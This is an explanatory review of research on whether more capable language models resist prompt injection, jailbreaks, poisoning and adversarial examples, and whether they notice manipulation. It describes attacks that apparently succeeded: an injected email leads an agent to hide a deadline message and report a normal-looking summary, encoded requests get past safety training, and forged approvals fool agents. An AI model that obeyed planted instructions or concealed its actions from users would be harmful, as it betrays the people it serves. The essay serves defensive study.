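# Does Greater Capability Make AI Models Harder to Manipulate and Better at Noticing It?

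## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Large language models are AI systems trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to act as assistants. Many now work as agents, using software tools to read email, edit files or operate a web browser for someone. They take instructions in ordinary language, so anyone who can get text in front of a model can try to steer it. An adversarial input is one designed to make a model behave against the wishes of its user or developer. As models improve, it could change how easily these inputs manipulate them and how well the models notice when they have been manipulated.

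A user asks an agent with access to their inbox to check for anything urgent. One of the messages is a fake marketing email from an attacker, which tells the agent to mark another message, about a critical deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one of 41 scenarios from a public competition in which 464 people attacked agents running on 13 models. In the successful attack it illustrates, the agent marks the deadline message as read and then gives the user a summary that looks normal.

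The agent could have behaved in other ways. It could have ignored the instruction and warned the user about the suspicious email, or ignored it and said nothing. It could also have obeyed and then mentioned what it had done, in which case the user would still have a chance to find the deadline message. (Had the instruction been to send money, a candid report afterwards would have helped much less.)

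The question concerns two properties of a model. Susceptibility is how readily an adversarial input changes what the model does, and robustness is its opposite. Self-monitoring is the model's ability to notice that something has manipulated its input, output or internal state. A model can resist manipulation without noticing it. For example, an agent that has learned to treat an email's contents purely as material to summarise will ignore an instruction planted there, much as it ignores "click here to unsubscribe". A model can also be good at detecting manipulation and still be susceptible to it. It might identify planted instructions whenever it is asked to look for them, yet follow them in the middle of a task when nobody has asked.

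The agent's report to the user is only indirect evidence of what it noticed. It might recognise the attack and not mention it. Or it might report "I marked one message as read" with no sign that it noticed a stranger had asked for this.

The competition's scoring shows how a single number can easily blend susceptibility and self-monitoring. Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. A second judge scored the agent's visible reply from 0 to 10 on criteria that always included concealment, and an attack had to score above 7 on each criterion. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to satisfy both judges, so an agent that did the damage and then admitted it would count as having withstood the attack. This is a reasonable way to score attackers, who want to stay hidden, but finding out whether susceptibility and self-monitoring change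 together requires keeping the two judgements separate.

An external safeguard, which is a classifier or filter that runs outside the model, can also detect manipulation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "probes" that inspect the results of tool calls and flag anything resembling an injected instruction before the model acts on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the document of test results released with the model, reports that in one set of attacks on coding tasks, 0.56% of attempts succeeded against the model alone and 0.18% succeeded with the probes switched on. The probes made the product safer without changing how susceptible the model itself was.

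### Where adversarial input enters

The hidden email instruction is an indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content a model reads during a task, such as a web page, document or email. The user is the victim and usually never sees the text. The attacker does not need to pick a target, because one passage planted on a public web page can reach every agent that reads it. Agents are exposed to this because most of their work is reading other people's content.

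A jailbreak is a prompt by which a user gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. The user is the attacker, acting against the developer's wishes. An injection requires the model to work out whose instructions count, whereas a jailbreak comes from someone it is normally supposed to obey, so the model has to recognise what the instructions are really asking for. A model could improve at one of these tasks and not at the other.

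Data poisoning happens much earlier, when an attacker plants examples in the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The aim is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a particular phrase. Without the trigger, a backdoored model can look normal on every ordinary test. Poisoning is also the hardest case for self-monitoring, because there may be no suspicious text in the model's input, and the model would have to detect the manipulation in its own parameters.

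The oldest of these lines of research concerns adversarial examples, which are ordinary inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. The standard case is a photograph with pixel changes too small for a person to see. The rough counterpart in text is altering or adding tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. These attacks exploit quirks in how the network turns inputs into outputs rather than persuading the model of anything, so a better grasp of language or human motives won't necessarily help against them.

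The categories overlap. A perturbed image can carry a jailbreak, and researchers have extended indirect prompt injection from text to images. Still, whether capable models are harder to manipulate may depend on the kind of attack, such as a poisoned training set or a deceptive email, so a result about one kind does not necessarily apply to the others.

### Scale and capability

An AI model's scale is easy to confuse with its capability. Scale means the size of a model and its training, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), training data or training compute. Developers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the arithmetic steps of a training run. Capability means how well a model performs legitimate tasks, usually measured by benchmark scores.

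The compute used to train a model is now a poor guide to its capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argues that better training methods, or algorithmic progress, have driven most of the recent gains. Jared Kaplan is a co-founder and the chief science officer of Anthropic, and has access to figures that AI companies normally keep secret. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports Anthropic's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, including some that set performance records. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, warned that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss some of the stronger models, but added that compute remains an important foundation for AI research.

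Part of the explanation is that training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it does so. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model practises tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts. Pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) lists Kaplan's comparisons of models' pretraining losses with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, have almost the same loss (about 0.902 to 0.904) but score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have near-identical losses, with scores of 130, 133 and 140.

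The index scores come from differing test configurations, so a gap of three points may mean little, but a gap of 22 points is harder to attribute to those differences. The comparison also concerns only pretraining, not total compute, which includes reinforcement learning. The pattern is not permanent either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but has been improving again since GPT-5.3.

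An outside estimate supports the same conclusion as Kaplan's article. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines a long-run capability trend with data on models' training compute, and estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, two models trained with the same compute but released two years apart could differ in capability about as much as two models from the same year whose compute differs 36-fold.

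Researchers can test how scale affects resistance to manipulation by training several sizes of one model on the same recipe and then attacking them all. Comparing the models that companies have released gives evidence about capability, but those models also differ in other ways. Kaplan describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, and also to be a harmless assistant. Developers may include adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. If a newer model is both more capable and more robust, the extra capability may have produced the robustness, or the developer may have worked on both.

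More capable models could instead be easier to manipulate. Inverse scaling is a trend in which larger models do worse on some measure, and robustness to some kind of attack could be such a measure.

### Attack success rate

The usual measure of susceptibility is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its goal. The result depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Participants in the competition could try an attack, look at the agent's response, and only then decide whether to submit it for judging. After the organisers removed duplicates, there were 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, so the success rate was 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues report the share of attempts, but another team could report the share of submissions and get a rate four times as high from the same data.

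Attackers can also try more than once. "ASR at k" is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If every attempt had the same chance p of succeeding, and the attempts were independent, then each would fail with probability 1 − p and all k would fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So:

ASR at k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The Opus 5 system card includes measurements that can be used to check this formula. Anthropic took 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, all of which had worked well against several models, and ran them against its own models and those of competitors. Single attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If 15 attempts were independent, the chance that all of them fail would be 0.969 to the 15th power, or about 0.62, so at least one would succeed about 38% of the time. The measured figure was 20.0%. (Anthropic tested competitors' models through their public services,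 which may include external safeguards, so these numbers may describe more than the model alone.) The gap for Opus 5 is smaller but in the same direction. With a single-attempt success rate of 0.2%, the formula gives about 3.0% within 15 attempts, and the measured figure was 2.0%.

Anthropic does not discuss the shortfall, but the likely reason is that attempts are correlated, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 15.5% of the time in one fifth of the scenarios and never in the rest. The average is still 3.1%. Fifteen attempts will break about 92% of the easy scenarios and none of the hard ones, so the overall ASR at 15 is about 18%, close to what Anthropic measured. Extra attempts add little because most are made on scenarios that are already broken or cannot be broken. Uneven difficulty always makes the true figure lower than the one the formula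 gives for the average p.

Another test in the same system card shows the unevenness. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer's graphical interface. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning switched on, 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or about 15. If the successes had been independent, about nine of the 14 scenarios should have had at least one. Instead, they all came from a single scenario, where roughly 7.5% of attempts succeeded, so the 0.54% average doesn't describe any of the scenarios well.

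That automated attacker was adaptive. An adaptive attack is refined against the model or defence under test, rather than taken from a fixed list. Adaptation can create correlation in the opposite direction, since an attacker who learns from failures should do better on later attempts. The competition shows little sign of this in aggregate, where successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts. But this average covers hundreds of people of very uneven skill and could easily hide a few who were learning fast.

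An ASR therefore depends partly on the attacker's capability and knowledge. A target that resists a weak attacker may not resist a strong one. When the attacker is also an AI model, the difference in capability between it and its target is called the capability gap. Competitors could see the whole conversation leading up to the planted text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in the real world.

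## The main views of what capability does to vulnerability

Researchers disagree about whether more capable models are easier or harder to manipulate. Some expect capability to increase vulnerability, because the skills that make a model useful to its user also make it useful to an attacker. Others expect capability to help with defence. Several teams that have compared models think how a developer trains a model matters far more than how capable it is. Another view is that some attacks will work at any level of capability, because the model lacks the information needed to recognise them.

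### Capability increases vulnerability

The simplest argument that capability increases vulnerability is that developers train models to follow instructions in text, and an injected instruction is also text. *Silent Egress* (2026), a paper on agents that leak data after reading a web page, describes a "capability–vulnerability trade-off". A model that uses tools more reliably will also make the attacker's tool calls more reliably. A larger context window (the amount of text a model can read at once) leaves more room for planted text, and better reasoning makes it easier to carry out an attack with several steps. A perfect instruction-follower would do exactly what the injection said. The paper's experiments used a model with only 7 billion parameters, so they didn't test whether the argument holds for larger models.

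Some early evidence comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners from 99 submissions. One winner tested prompt injection with 1,000 examples. In each, the model was told to repeat or capitalise sentences and not to follow any instructions inside them. It was then given several ordinary sentences with correct outputs, followed by a sentence containing a command, which it was supposed to repeat or capitalise like the others.

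The organisers measured loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the correct output, so lower is better. Small models had high losses because they couldn't even do the copying. Loss fell until about 10²¹ FLOPs of training compute and then rose in every series of models. McKenzie and colleagues think the larger models had begun to follow the injected commands. The highest losses at large scale came from GPT-3 and Anthropic models that their developers had trained further on human ratings, which fits this explanation.

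Loss can rise without much change in what a model does, though. If the probability of the correct output falls from 10% to 1%, the loss doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, but the model would probably be wrong either way. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's PaLM on the contest's tasks. The largest PaLM used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest, and performance recovered at that size on six of the 11 tasks. Prompt injection was one of four that kept getting worse. Adding one worked example to the prompt made performance on it recover too, but the largest PaLM still did little or no better than the smallest. Most of the contest's models had only been pretrained, so the contest's result is weak evidence about models that developers have since trained to resist injections.

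More recent evidence points in the same direction. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models that rank search results by planting text in documents to make the models rank those documents first. Larger models were generally more vulnerable.

New skills can also make a model vulnerable to new attacks. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) point out that pretraining is far broader than safety training, so a model has abilities that its safety training did not cover, a problem they call mismatched generalisation. In one test, they wrote 32 harmful requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a harmful answer to 3% of them and an unclear response to 91%, mostly because it could not read the encoding. GPT-4 could read it, and complied with 34%. Role-play attacks,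 by contrast, were less effective on GPT-4, with the success rate of one falling from 97% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 75%.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt expect the number of abilities that need safeguards to keep growing as models scale. They argue for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter can't catch a request written in a cipher it can't decode. They also identify competing objectives as a problem that scale alone would not fix. Training rewards a model for following instructions, continuing text plausibly and refusing harmful requests, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses mismatched generalisation to explain why attacks that fail separately can succeed when combined.

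By the same reasoning, a model that learns more from each training example should need fewer poisoned examples to pick up a backdoor.

### Capability helps defence

The idea of a "perfect instruction-follower" is confusing when instructions conflict. In the Inverse Scaling task, the prompt told the models to ignore later commands, so a model that obeyed the injection was failing to follow the original instruction. A more capable model might be better at working out which instruction takes priority.

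Developers also train this ability directly. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, a paper from OpenAI, compare existing language models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They propose ranking the sources of text. The system message, which the application's developer writes, ranks highest, followed by the user's messages and then by the output of tools such as web searches. The training works as follows:

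1. The researchers generate conversations in which a lower-ranked instruction either fits with the higher-ranked ones or doesn't. A customer who asks a car-sales bot to speak Spanish has made a compatible request. A web page that asks for the user's chat history has not.
2. For compatible instructions, they take a compound request, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and place its parts at different ranks. They train the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request.
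3. For incompatible instructions, they train the model to answer as if it had never seen them, or to refuse if it can't proceed. To produce injections for web results, they use reinforcement learning to train a second model, rewarding it when it confuses the target.
4. They fine-tune the target on both kinds of example, together with ordinary tasks that preserve its other abilities.

On GPT-3.5 Turbo, this improved robustness by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training, including jailbreaks. The model also became more likely to refuse some harmless prompts that looked like attacks.

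Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also from OpenAI, state the rule more exactly. Start with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and go through the roles from highest rank to lowest. Let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy role i's instructions. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set is not empty, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

Suppose a developer requires every response to be in JSON (a data format), the user wants the response to include the word "kiwi", and a web page contains an instruction to write in plain prose. The user's request narrows the acceptable responses, and the web page's instruction has no effect. But taken literally, the rule allows any planted instruction that doesn't contradict a higher-ranking one, such as a request to copy someone in on a reply. Wallace and colleagues avoided this by treating every instruction in a tool's output as illegitimate,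 which is safe but crude.

Guo and colleagues train the model against an attacker model without safety guardrails. The attacker writes a lower-ranked message, tries it on the current version of the model, and revises it within a fixed budget. The model then trains on the result, so the attacks get harder as it improves. The underlying tasks are easy, so a failure usually comes from mishandling the conflict. A short program grades the responses. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, so the model can't score well by refusing everything.

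GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Human attackers who could refine their attempts succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%. But when Guo and colleagues froze the improved model and trained an attacker against it, the attacker's success rate started low and kept rising.

This is good evidence that the training works, but not that capability helps, since GPT-5-Mini scored 83% on a graduate-level science benchmark both before and after training. The case for capability has to rest on other evidence. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found that larger models learned more from each adversarial training example, though they needed more compute to reach the same robustness. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes training models to reason about how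 the system's and user's instructions relate before answering, which builds on their existing reasoning ability. A capable model can also serve as the attacker during training, as GPT-Red does for OpenAI's production models.

Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to trust text according to its label, which creates a weakness that better reasoning might not fix. If an attacker forges a privileged label, or the surrounding software applies one by mistake, the training makes the model more likely to obey the mislabelled text. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) therefore concludes that correct labelling is a security requirement.

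### The training recipe decides most

If GPT-5-Mini can become so much more robust with almost no change in capability, differences between models may mostly reflect what their developers trained them to resist. After their competition, Dziemian and colleagues concluded that robustness appears "more strongly determined by model family and its training recipe" than by raw capability. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 have similar scores on the science benchmark, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often.

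A more capable model can also be more vulnerable than a weaker one from the same developer. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, attacks compromised 26.3% of runs with GPT-5 but only 8.4% with the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated injected instructions as legitimate steps in the task and carried them out alongside the user's request, which it completed in 94.3% of attacked runs. This looks much like the trade-off that *Silent Egress* describes. But the newer GPT-5.4 was compromised in only 12.6% of runs, so the pattern did not persist as OpenAI's models advanced.

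*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) compares smaller open models that perform an ordinary task about equally well. Attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5, 42.5% against the 14-billion version, which the researchers ran in compressed form, and 27.1% against the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. The paper names training recipes and conversation formatting as plausible causes of the differences. Architecture may also matter. Yin and colleagues found strong resistance in encoder–decoder models, where one part of the network reads the input and another writes the output, although the ones they tested were also small.

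A model can have a low attack success rate because it fails at the task itself. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports that models given raw web pages often failed before producing any usable output, so neither the attacker nor the user got what they wanted. When the pages were converted to plain text, small models followed injections 8.0% of the time, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for other classes of model.

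The larger problem with this view is that "recipe" can mean almost any difference between two models other than their benchmark scores. The view explains little until someone identifies the specific difference responsible, as Guo and colleagues did. The recipe also may not explain everything. Models in the Claude 4.5 family presumably share much of their recipe, yet the more capable ones were more robust in Dziemian and colleagues' competition.

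### Some vulnerability remains at any capability

All of this assumes that a good enough model could tell a legitimate request from an attack, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) doubt in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. In their example, an email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent can't decide whether to issue the refund by separating instructions from data, because what matters is whether the approval is real. If it ignores all such claims, it will ignore genuine approvals too.

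Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their argument on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In this theory, whether sharing information is appropriate depends on the sender, the receiver, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions that authorise sharing it. They extend the theory from sharing information to any action an agent might take. An attacker can make a false claim about one of these features that, if true, would make the action appropriate.

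One test of existing defences ran two of Meta's injection classifiers, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on 4,200 pairs of emails. The emails in each pair were identical except for one clause. In one version, the clause claimed that someone had already authorised the user's assistant to act, for instance under a company policy. In the other, it was neutral, such as a remark that an automated reply would be fine.

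They report the results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen email claiming authority a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen neutral one. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Prompt Guard's AUROC was 0.43, so it gave the neutral email the higher score slightly more often than not. Prompt Guard 2's was 0.59.

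Based on these scores, the classifiers miss this kind of manipulation, but it may still be detectable. Neither version contained the crude override phrases that such classifiers are meant to detect. The classifiers also received only the email, while the correct action depended on the user's instructions. The assistant should have answered both versions if the user had asked it to handle replies, and neither if the user had asked only for a summary.

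Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also gave the emails to an agent running on Llama 3.3 70B, along with the user's instructions. When the user had asked only for a summary, the agent still replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the neutral ones. The false claim raised the reply rate by only about four percentage points, so the agent's main failing was ignoring the limits of the user's request. A more capable model might well follow those limits better.

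An adaptive attack is stronger evidence for their view. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write and revise emails against an agent running on the same model. The attack succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The successful emails often included a forged earlier message from the user, which the agent could not check. Without further changes, the best of them also worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

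If an agent sees exactly the same information whether an approval is real or forged, then whatever its policy, it must act with the same probability p in both cases. Its chance of wrongly acting on the forgery is p, and its chance of wrongly blocking the real request is 1 − p. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. Greater intelligence can't change this, because the agent has no other information to reason from.

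This proves a trade-off between security and usefulness, but only for pairs of situations that are indistinguishable. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that the theorem doesn't show such pairs exist in every deployment, and that verification can remove them. The agent could look up the approval in the company's records or ask the user, though this would take time and reduce its autonomy.

Even where the trade-off applies, it can be tolerable. Suppose 1% of refund requests of this kind are forged, paying a forged one costs £500, and blocking a genuine one costs £10 in delay. Paying every request costs an average of £5 per request and blocking every request costs £9.90, so the agent should pay. If 3% are forged, paying costs £15 and blocking costs £9.70, so the agent should block them.

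Stronger claims are common. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a post about how much harder Claude Opus 5 is to attack than its predecessor, the security expert Bruce Schneier writes that preventing prompt injection "is impossible in the general case". One reader replied that the paper Schneier cites is about jailbreaks, and that a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument would hold even with such an architecture, because a correctly labelled email can still contain a lie, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Schneier's.

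### Where the views make different predictions

The views are partly compatible, since a new skill can open a route for attackers and also help developers close it. But they predict different results in some experiments.

One test compares models of different sizes trained with the same recipe and no adversarial training. If capability increases vulnerability, attacks should succeed more often on the larger models, at least once the models can understand the attacks. If the training recipe matters most, success rates should not consistently rise or fall with size. People who expect capability to help defence could accept either result, but they should expect larger models to improve more when all sizes are then trained on the same number of attacks.

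Comparing models that have equal benchmark scores but come from different developers tests more directly how much the training recipe matters. The more their attack success rates differ, the less capability can explain how vulnerable a model is.

Which attacks succeed also helps distinguish these views. If new skills create new ways to attack a model, some attacks should work only on strong models, as the encoded requests did with GPT-4. If missing context is the main problem, successful attacks on the best models should increasingly involve claims that the agent can't check, and giving the agent more information should help more than making it more capable. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian provide some evidence from a test without an attacker. GPT-5.4 sent unapproved messages to outsiders in 34% of scenarios and GPT-5.2 did so in 65%. When the user stated that external messages needed approval,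 the rates fell to zero and 12%, respectively. The extra information helped both models, but the newer one made fewer mistakes with or without it.

The trade-off also predicts that an agent that can't verify claims can avoid accepting forged approvals only by rejecting some genuine ones, so a test has to count both kinds of error. If a more capable model made neither error with the same information, the forgeries must have contained clues that weaker models missed.

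## Whether model size alone changes robustness

The first studies to compare different sizes of the same model used image classifiers. They found that larger networks could become much more robust, but those networks had also been trained on attacks. The results for language models are much less consistent.

### Image classifiers

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described adversarial training as one problem nested inside another:

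min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and L the loss. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the alteration δ, from an allowed set S, that raises the loss most. In the outer problem, the developer chooses parameters that keep the average loss low even after the worst alteration. In practice, the developer runs an attack on each training image and then trains the network on the altered version.

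Researchers found that a network needs far more capacity to withstand attacks than to classify unaltered images. A network that only has to separate the training images needs only a fairly simple boundary between the classes. A robust network must also give the same answer everywhere in a small region around each image, so its boundary has to bend around all of those regions. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% (chance) to about 90% once networks had roughly 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at 3 million.

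Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that one kind of robustness requires many parameters. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. A low constant means that small alterations have small effects. Suppose a model f with p parameters fits n training examples, each with d dimensions, more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. Then, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

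Lip(f) ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p)

σ² is the noise level and ε is how far the model's average squared error on the training data falls below it. With about as many parameters as examples (p = n), the minimum is proportional to √d, which is large for images. It falls to a constant only when p reaches nd. Quadrupling the number of parameters halves the minimum.

The proof is mainly a counting argument. In many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so it is very unlikely to match random labels. For one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L, the chance of matching all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about e^(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/p).

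This rules out small models that are smooth and fit the data this closely, but a network with far more than nd parameters can still be far from smooth, with an enormous Lipschitz constant. The bound applies to the model's steepest slope anywhere, not its accuracy on attacked test images. It also doesn't apply if a developer stops training before the model fits the noise. The theorem uses straight-line distance, while most experiments limit the change to each pixel. Bubeck and Sellke believe a similar law holds in that case but have not proved it.

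They also offer a calculation for real data, which they call highly speculative. Photographs have fewer effective dimensions than pixels. Using a rough guess at the number of effective dimensions, they estimate that robust models for ImageNet, a set of 14 million photographs, would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks trained robustly on ImageNet at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. Applying this estimate to language models would be a mistake. The theorem requires a model to fit its training data below the noise level, and a language model probably never does, because developers usually train it on most of its text only once or a few times.

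Mathematicians are still extending the theorem. Bubeck and Sellke assumed that a network's weights are not astronomically large. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) studies two-layer networks without that assumption, and *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) studies another broad class of data distributions.

The best measurements of how robustness grows with scale come from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and let the attacker change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, always with adversarial training. If the synthetic images were perfect, their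 formula for the loss would be:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. A larger model shrinks only the first term. With a fixed amount of data, the loss can't fall below B/D^β + E, however large the model becomes.

A lack of training data limited robustness more than model size did. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images, reached 71.59% accuracy under attack, compared with 70.69% for the previous leading method's 267-million-parameter network, which used the same training compute. The best network from Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71%, up from 46% for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network in 2017, although the two groups used different attacks.

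Their formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, or 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs. Accuracy would level off partly because some attacks change what a picture shows. Three team members and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 test images that fooled the best network, and the team judged 727 of them invalid because the labelled object was no longer recognisable. If people would classify all the other test images correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.46%. That is close to the predicted limit, but three researchers are a very small sample. Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to only 79.49%, so most of its errors are real failures.

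Robust accuracy seems to have moved little since 2024. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten CIFAR-10 models from a public leaderboard, with robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69%, and describes the top one as state of the art. In *VanillaBench* (2026), robust models score between 27% and 64% under the same limit on pixel changes. Neither paper includes a model that matches the 73.71% from 2024. The robust models in *VanillaBench* also get only 82% to 94% of unaltered images right, while an ordinary model gets 99.44%.

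### Language models before adversarial training

These image networks were all trained on attacks, so their results don't isolate the effect of size. Howe and colleagues tested language models before and after adversarial training. They mainly used Pythia, a family of ten models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. They also used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, which are more capable but have less well-documented training.

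They turned each model into a classifier by replacing the part that outputs the next token with one that chooses between two labels. They then trained it on 20,000 examples of each task. In two tasks, the model decided whether an email is spam (Spam) or whether a film review is positive (IMDB). In two others, it chose which of two conversations shows an AI assistant being more helpful or more harmless. The last two tasks, which they ran only on Pythia, were checking whether two passwords match and which of two words is longer.

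All three attacks add a short string of tokens, often gibberish, to the end of the text. RandomToken tries random strings until one works or it reaches its limit. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses the model's gradients to choose better tokens, so the attacker needs access to its weights. BEAST builds a string one token at a time and keeps the most promising candidates. Howe and colleagues counted an attack as a success only if the model had classified the original text correctly, so that a weak model's ordinary mistakes would not be counted as successful attacks.

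Size seemed to help a great deal on film reviews, where the GCG attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference on word length. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the larger ones did somewhat better on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

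Success rates therefore neither rose nor fell consistently with size, as the view that the training recipe matters most predicts.

Random variation explains some of the unevenness. Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an earlier report on the Pythia experiments, that the random seed, or the choice between nearly identical training checkpoints, could matter more than doubling a model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. They tested this by starting from several checkpoints in the last 3% of pretraining. Their explanation is that training can end in many solutions that work equally well on ordinary text, and nothing in ordinary training favours the ones that also resist attacks.

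In one test, robustness did improve steadily with size. When Howe and colleagues used GCG to try to make the chat versions of Qwen2.5 answer harmful questions, larger models resisted more often. However, these versions had already received safety training, so the result combines the effects of size and training.

### Larger models and adversarial training

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers on attacks in repeated rounds. In each round, they attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds. With more training, it fell below 5% for models of all sizes.

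Larger models were more sample-efficient, meaning they needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more compute overall because each round used much more. A larger model is therefore more useful when attacks are scarce because people have to write them by hand. When a program can generate attacks easily, a smaller model reaches the same robustness with less compute.

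The gain in sample efficiency is weaker evidence for capability than it appears. Larger models that started out more robust kept their lead but did not extend it, so some of the difference existed before adversarial training. The training schedule also complicates the comparison. To spend similar compute at each size, Howe and colleagues gave the largest Pythia model five rounds and the smallest 60, and raised the strength of GCG from 8 steps to 64 over each model's full schedule. By round five, the largest model was training on 64-step attacks and the smallest on attacks of about 13 steps. The schedule can't be the whole explanation, because in their 2024 experiments, on models up to 1 billion parameters, larger models also learned faster, apparently without such a schedule.

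Models trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that was not in their training, and size made no difference to how well this resistance carried over. But when the attacker moved the attack string from the end of a spam-task email to a point 90% of the way through, the larger models kept most of their resistance, while the smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted the string when it came at the beginning. Even the largest models had learned something fairly narrow, perhaps to ignore gibberish near the end.

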